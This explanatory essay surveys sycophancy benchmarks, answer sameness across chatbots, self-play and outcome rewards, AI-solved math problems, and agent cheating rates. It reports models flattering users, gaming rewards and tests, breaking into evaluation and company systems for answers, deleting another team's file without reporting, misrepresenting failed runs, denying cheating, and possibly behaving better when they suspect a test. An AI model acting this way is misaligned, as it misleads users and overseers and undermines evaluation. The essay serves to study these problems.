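In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models protected a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep. A model can do this by validating the user's feelings, avoiding clear guidance, accepting the user's view of the situation, or siding with the user in a dispute. GPT-4o labelled each answer for the first three behaviours, and its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators at least 83% of the time.

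The models validated the user in 72% of their answers to 3,027 requests for advice, compared with 22% of human answers. They avoided giving clear guidance in 84% of answers, compared with 21% for people. Across these requests and a set of Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the poster, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did.

To test the fourth behaviour, the team took 1,591 of the forum's disputes in which readers had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. The models then judged whether the narrator of each version was in the wrong. On average, they cleared both narrators in 48% of disputes.

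| Model | Validates on advice requests, points above humans | Accepts doubtful assumptions, points above 50% | Clears both sides of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54 | 32 | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52 | 28 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 34 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 45 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51 | 29 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 | 32 | 68% |
| Average of all 11 | 50 | 36 | 48% |

This version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. It had caused no scandal, yet it was already far more validating than people are.

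The 48% figure is hard to interpret as flattery. When the team rewrote the stories in the third person, which removed the user from the dispute, GPT-4o still cleared both sides 35% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did so 68% of the time, compared with 67% in the first person. Much of this score may therefore come from a general reluctance to blame the central character of a one-sided story. Validation depended much more on the user being involved. GPT-4o validated both sides in 69% of disputes told in the first person and 29% in the third, while Llama's rate fell from 57% to 4%.

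The rewritten stories are another source of error. Wang (2026) audited the benchmark in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. If a rewritten story leaves out what the narrator did wrong, clearing the narrator can be fair. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points, but the rate remained substantial.

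Wang also tested DeepSeek-R1, which cleared both sides 49% of the time, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share a base, and R1 had far more outcome training, which could explain its lower sycophancy. But the difference could also come from R1's own SFT and preference training, or from its reasoning before it answers.

To look for a cause, Cheng and colleagues applied their labels to public preference data. In 1,445 pairs of answers to advice requests, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred answers were also indirect more often (58% compared with 54%). Both differences were statistically reliable, and the team found the same pattern in 10,000 pairs from another dataset. Strong optimization could enlarge these small differences. However, preferred answers were no more likely to accept the user's view of the situation,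 so these data do not explain why the models accepted it so often.

### Scores from 2026

The newest scores come from *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), published in November. Klem and Peters gave parts of the ELEPHANT benchmark to four newer models, testing each in the public chatbot app and through the API, which software developers use. The American companies have since released stronger models. The table combines the scores for all four behaviours.

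| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These are raw rates, so they can't be compared with the 45-point gap between models and people. The study included only disputes and posts about personal conflict, where some validation may be ordinary tact.

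Most sycophancy studies have tested models only through the API, but three of the four models Klem and Peters tested were more sycophantic in the app, where most people use them. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app, mainly because it cleared both sides of a dispute 43.0% of the time there, compared with 82.3% through the API. Apps often add hidden instructions, memory or software that passes a request to another model, and Klem and Peters could not tell which of these affected the results. If the app and API used the same weights, something other than training caused the 39-point difference in DeepSeek's rate. Ranking chatbots by sycophancy therefore doesn't show how their training methods rank.

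A newer model can also be less sycophantic on one measure and more sycophantic on another. Klem and Peters cite an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who rated the intensity of overt praise in long conversations. Through the API, the average fell from 1.98 for GPT-4o to 0.77 for GPT-5. In the ELEPHANT results, GPT-5 also validated users less and sided with both parties less often, but it accepted doubtful assumptions more often than any other model. A user might notice that GPT-5 gives fewer compliments but not that it has accepted a doubtful assumption.

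### Similar answers from competing companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied sameness in the answers of more than 70 models. From WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, they selected 26,070 requests that have many acceptable answers. More than half asked for creative writing, and 15% asked for ideas. For 100 of these requests, the team sampled 50 answers from each model at a temperature of 1.0 and converted the answers into vectors.

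When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in China and the United States, had an average similarity of 0.81. Both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

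Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but that is too low a baseline for these figures, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models to find pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang's tests of repetition within a model, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8. Models therefore do seem to repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

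The evidence for sameness between different companies' models is weaker by this standard. The lowest average score between two models, 0.71, is about what two models would score if they always had different ideas. A score of 0.81 is stronger evidence of sameness.

Counting ideas avoids the problem with vectors. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86. In Jiang's data, 90.2% of the answers used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, although *Artificial Hivemind* describes a second cluster around "time is a weaver".

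Chatbots from competing companies clearly share a favourite metaphor for time, the river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study measured how often people choose that metaphor today. Schaeffer's team ran a small pilot to measure this, but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

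### What could make rival chatbots alike

Training on shared web text is one possible cause of the sameness. If it explains most of it, base models from different developers should already favour the same answers when they write as assistants. The metaphor experiments by Fortier and colleagues partly support this. Each base model they tested strongly favoured one metaphor, which was a thief for the Olmo and Qwen models but a river for the Llama model.

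Companies may also train their chatbots on one another's outputs, directly or through chatbot text on the web. If so, a chatbot should be especially similar to the models it learned from. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models and some Qwen models were unusually similar even to models from other families. This could be because many developers trained on GPT answers, or because GPT models give the most typical answers.

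Similar preference data could also make different companies' models give similar answers. If so, their answers should become more alike during preference training. Jiang's team had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating when answers were of similar quality. If different companies' reward models arbitrarily scored the same answer highest among equally good ones, training would push rival chatbots towards that answer. However, correlations usually fall when the range of quality narrows, so part of the drop is a statistical effect. The study also compared reward models with people, which doesn't show whether reward models share preferences that people lack.

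The main comparison in *Artificial Hivemind* is between finished chatbots, so it can't separate these causes, and Jiang and colleagues leave the question open. A better test would give the same requests to base models from several developers and to the same models after SFT, after preference training and after outcome training. Finding the stage at which different developers' models converge on similar answers would narrow down the cause. Olmo and Tülu have public checkpoints for such a test, but the companies behind the most widely used chatbots do not release theirs.

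## Discoveries and cheating by agents trained on outcomes

Companies increasingly sell their models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Checking whether a program runs or a proof holds is usually easier than writing a good solution for the model to imitate, so developers rely heavily on outcome rewards when they train agents. In 2026, AI models solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. They also cheated in tests, sometimes so often that evaluators could not use the results. Outcome training may have led to both, because a model searching for anything that earns the reward can find a new idea or a loophole.

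### Novelty from self-play

The most famous original idea from a trained machine is a Go move that predates today's chatbots. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win that game. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000.

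In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network for AlphaGo to predict strong players' moves in about 30 million positions, a form of imitation much like SFT. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself and rewarded it for winning. The rewarded network beat the imitating one in more than 80% of games. But AlphaGo also searched ahead, and the imitating network was better at proposing moves for that search. The team attributed this to humans picking a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on the single best one. Researchers later measured the same loss of variety in language models.

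A successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games. It started from random play and learned only from who won. For each move it ran 1,600 simulations, and each simulation first tried the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that began with move $a$, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for that move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $c$ is a constant. The network then trained to match each move's share of the simulations and to predict the winner.

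A quarter of the weight in $P(a)$ came from random noise. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of one in 10,000, and $c$ is 1. Without the noise, the move's bonus would be 0.002 after 400 simulations that have not tried it. If the noise gives the move a value of 0.1, the bonus becomes 0.5, which is enough for the search to try it. If the move then does well, $Q(a)$ rises, the search tries it more often, and the network learns to give it a higher probability.

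GRPO has no comparable step. It learns only from answers that the model samples, and if an answer has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each sample, a group of 16 samples would miss it about 99.8% of the time. The loss of rare solutions in many-sample tests may therefore be due more to how language models explore than to outcome rewards in general.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. During training, it rediscovered standard corner sequences and later came to prefer some that human players had not known. The team also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted human moves better but lost to the self-taught one. This is a cleaner comparison of imitation and reward than any that exists for a released chatbot. AlphaZero (2018) applied almost the same method to chess and shogi. In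 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading program, it won 155 and lost six.

Go suits this kind of training unusually well because the rules settle who has won, and winning is exactly what the designers care about. In other games, the score can differ from what the designers want. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a strategy that few people would have thought of, circling in a lagoon and hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

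### The case for learning from experience

Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, extended the argument to AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have used up most of the high-quality human text and that this text cannot contain new theorems or technologies, so agents will need to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example in mathematics is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

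They also object to preference training because, when a rater judges an answer without seeing what happens if someone acts on it, the model can't discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. This fits the mathematics of the exponential tilt, in which an unusual answer gains probability only if its reward is high. It also fits the poetry contest, where readers' preferences were almost unrelated to originality.

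Silver and Sutton's alternative is a grounded reward, one based on measurements of the world, such as a person's resting heart rate for a fitness goal or exam results for a student. Flattery is less likely to improve these measurements than a rater's score, but they are still proxies. A tutor rewarded for exam results could drill the student on likely questions and teach little else. Silver and Sutton propose letting users adjust which measurements count, so that a small amount of feedback can correct a badly chosen reward. The reward would then depend on users' approval again, through the choice of measurements. Whether flattery also returns probably depends on how quickly users notice that something is wrong, and in Cheng's experiments people rated approving advice more highly when it was bad for them.

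### Open problems solved in 2026

Of the subjects people care about for their own sake, mathematics is the most like Go, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%, and that 42% come with a complete Lean proof. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it produced results on roughly one in eleven.

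One of the papers concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the nontrivial zeros on the centre line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude them only from thin regions along its edges that narrow with height. The 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which rules out an eighth of the strip on each side. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

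Four days later OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional needs. The constraints outline a many-sided shape, and the best value lies at one of its corners. OpenAI's first result is an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of variables and constraints, not on how many digits the numbers have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners.

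On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space) maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper constructs a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), an internal model found the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

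To gauge the size of the wave of AI results, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

The record doesn't suggest that AI does best at counterexamples, even though a program can propose millions of candidates and a checker can reject the bad ones. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, they made up 21% (78 of 372). Most of the other results prove a general statement or refute one by a general argument, which takes a long chain of correct steps.

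### New results and new ideas

A correct solution to an old open problem easily counts as new and good, with less room for dispute than a story that a language model rated highly. Mathematicians also care whether the method is new.

Opinions differ on how original these results are. Leech and colleagues quote an assessment of the October zeta paper that found "nothing much" original in it. The paper does prove a new sieve (a tool for counting primes), but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The same release includes a 62-page proof about whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, and this looks more like a change of approach. The obvious plan was to define the whole numbers in terms of fractions, so that a 1970 result about whole numbers would carry over. Nobody could do it, and the new proof avoids that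 step.

The mathematician Roman Sauer gave the most detailed account of where an idea came from, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory. Sauer and a colleague had used it in a paper, which another mathematician extended in a second paper. OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems both used the trick and drew on the two papers. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

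The ingredients were already in the literature, and the decision to use them there was new. Much human mathematics works the same way, as Sauer says. The case also shows how hard it would be to measure diversity in proofs. A specialist in either problem would see a surprising import from another field, while someone counting techniques across the whole release would see the same technique twice. No published analysis has made such a count, so it is unknown whether the 372 solutions rest on hundreds of ideas or a few dozen.

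In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that there are "clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers" and expects mathematicians to do new things with them once they understand them. They have yet to understand most of the results. A verifier rewards a proof for being correct, not for being easy to learn from. R1-Zero's jumble of English and Chinese was a small example of what can happen when the reward ignores readability.

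### Research without an answer key

Much research cannot be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and had people grade the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the October 2026 round, at 65% of that standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports that none of six models fully met the standard on any task, though two of them led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

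The models' weaknesses were mostly in judgement. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so language models may be unreliable judges of originality. In one pilot experiment from the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

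Models do better when they can see whether an experiment has worked. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the comparison tested the choice of experiments rather than coding. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

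Jaffe and Sherburn's result shows that models have some research judgement. It is easier to reconcile with Epoch's if the important difference is feedback. An agent in TasteVal runs an experiment, sees the result and chooses again. An agent that must decide which of ten findings matters to a reader gets no such signal during the task or, presumably, in most of its training. Epoch found the same split within its own tasks. The work was better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required picking up a style from examples. Epoch's designers also produced a cleaner chart than Fable 5.1, which put too much information into one graph.

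This pattern is consistent with the idea that outcome rewards mainly teach a model skills whose results can be checked. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies differ in their models, tasks and scoring, and human experts also do worse without feedback.

### Why the record does not isolate outcome rewards

The mathematical results do not show that outcome-only training works better than training on imitation or approval, because no company has reported attempts on the same problems by the base model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model, which had helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems before its release, as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

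Pretraining probably matters a great deal. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules of Go, whereas the language model may not have had to invent Sauer's trick, because the published papers containing it could have been in its training data. Outcome training may have taught the model to recognize when such a trick applies, or to persist and check its work for long enough to use it.

How a model is used also matters. A team can run it many times, let it criticize its own drafts, select the problems, and keep only the successes. Leech and colleagues point out that all but ten of OpenAI's October results come without the prompts or a summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI also acknowledged that the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average is a poor guide to what that proof required. A mathematician worked with the models on the Riemann hypothesis, and readers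 can't tell from the finished proof how much of the work was his.

A fair comparison would give a base model, its RL-Zero descendant and the finished assistant the same recently solved problems and equal computing power, and check their attempts with a proof checker. All three models would have to date from before the solutions appeared, since the solutions might otherwise be in their training data. The base model would also need a prompt that gets it to write proofs. Such a test is expensive, and the base model might well solve nothing, which would show that post-training was necessary but not which part of it.

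The proofs are less open to cheating than most evidence about agents, because a model can't earn credit for a theorem by editing the test file. The main remaining loophole is a formal statement that doesn't mean what it should. The statement of the October zeta result is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the zeta function, which Leech and colleagues think leaves little room for rigging.

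### How often released models cheat

Software tasks give an agent many more ways to pass without doing the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this in its cybersecurity evaluations, where a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI counts a run as cheating if the model takes a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or probing the evaluation software for a leak. Every model cheated at least some of the time without being told to.

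Five models each cheated in about 8% to 14% of 475 runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With that many runs, each rate has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, or more if cheating clusters in a few tasks. The three OpenAI models are therefore statistically indistinguishable, and even the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is not large. AISI used a language model to detect cheating and treats the rates as lower bounds because that monitor can miss cases.

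A setup error made one evaluation impossible to solve. The model kept looking for another way and eventually tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of test answers. OpenAI found in a review that such cheating had been rising during an earlier training run.

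Cheating can make a model's ability impossible to measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and it considered neither figure reliable.

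In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. The tracker covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from the wider ranking reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

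| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

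Small differences in this table mean little. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for either of the two lowest Claude scores. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for one scenario to explain.

Gray Swan's measure also covers more than gaming a score. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This harmful shortcut is closer to carelessness than to tampering with a test, though rewarding only the amount of free space would encourage it.

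### What the spread between companies implies

Outcome rewards do not inevitably produce frequent cheating. Cheating rates vary widely among the leading companies' models, and some of the largest differences are between models from the same company. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The rate fell from 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. It seems unlikely that either company stopped using outcome rewards between versions.

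AISI found no clear relationship between a model's abilities and how often it cheats, and infers that the rate depends largely on the details of training, including alignment training. In the controlled experiments, removing a few cheating examples or tightening the verifier nearly eliminated the cheating, which supports this inference. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise presents reward hacking as something developers must design their training tasks to avoid.

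So a high rate of cheating is avoidable in tests like these, but the scores don't show how the better companies avoided it. They may have repaired their verifiers, penalized cheating that a monitor caught, added examples of honest failure, or relied on later preference training to correct the behavior. If they did it by repairing verifiers, that would mean outcome rewards are safe when the checks are good, whereas relying on preference training would mean that outcome rewards still teach cheating and a later stage hides or removes it. Every model in the table is a finished product, so the results don't show what outcome-only training would have produced.

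Every model in the table cheated on some tasks. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that does a million tasks would cheat in 8,000 of them.

A good score in one setting does not necessarily carry over to another. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on AISI's pre-release tests of a close predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt. The two results may be compatible, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a later model and Gray Swan's tasks are ordinary office and software work. Together they suggest that training can make a model behave well on everyday tasks while it still oversteps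 its instructions in hacking exercises, where aggressive methods are expected.

### Better aims or better recognition of tests

A low score has at least three possible explanations. The model may be more inclined to do what the user wants. It may have learned to avoid the specific tricks its developers penalized. Or it may cheat less when the task looks like a test.

The score alone can't separate the first explanation from the third. Suppose one model cheats on 0.8% of tasks, whether or not it thinks they are tests. Another recognizes 96% of tests and never cheats on those, but cheats on 20% of all other tasks. Both would score 0.8%. In real use, if nothing looks like a test, the second would cheat 25 times as often as the first. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model could still notice that a scenario resembles other tests.

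There are reasons to take the possibility seriously. The late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. AISI also saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway, so those models had the concept of cheating. When asked afterwards, they did not consistently admit what they had tried, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of that may have been honest confusion about the rules. In many other cases the reasoning didn't mention the cheating, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would have missed it.

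Still, none of this shows that the OpenAI and Anthropic models scored low because they recognized tests. For that to be true, they would have to recognize tests much better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash do, or react to them very differently. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could also have improved in general.

Planted loopholes can be used to examine the second explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) added loopholes to a standard set of coding and command-line tasks so that software can detect when a model exploits them, without relying on a language model's opinion. It also varied how much the prompt told the model about the loophole. If a general instruction to respect the purpose of the task prevents even exploits that nobody anticipated, that is better evidence that the model can act on the user's intention than if a prompt prevents only the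 exploits it names.

Researchers could test the third explanation by using the o3 study's method to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader, then running both on the planted loopholes. A model with better aims should not exploit the loopholes under either belief. Developers could also compare a model's score with its behaviour in ordinary use by checking a random sample of finished jobs for the same kinds of shortcut.
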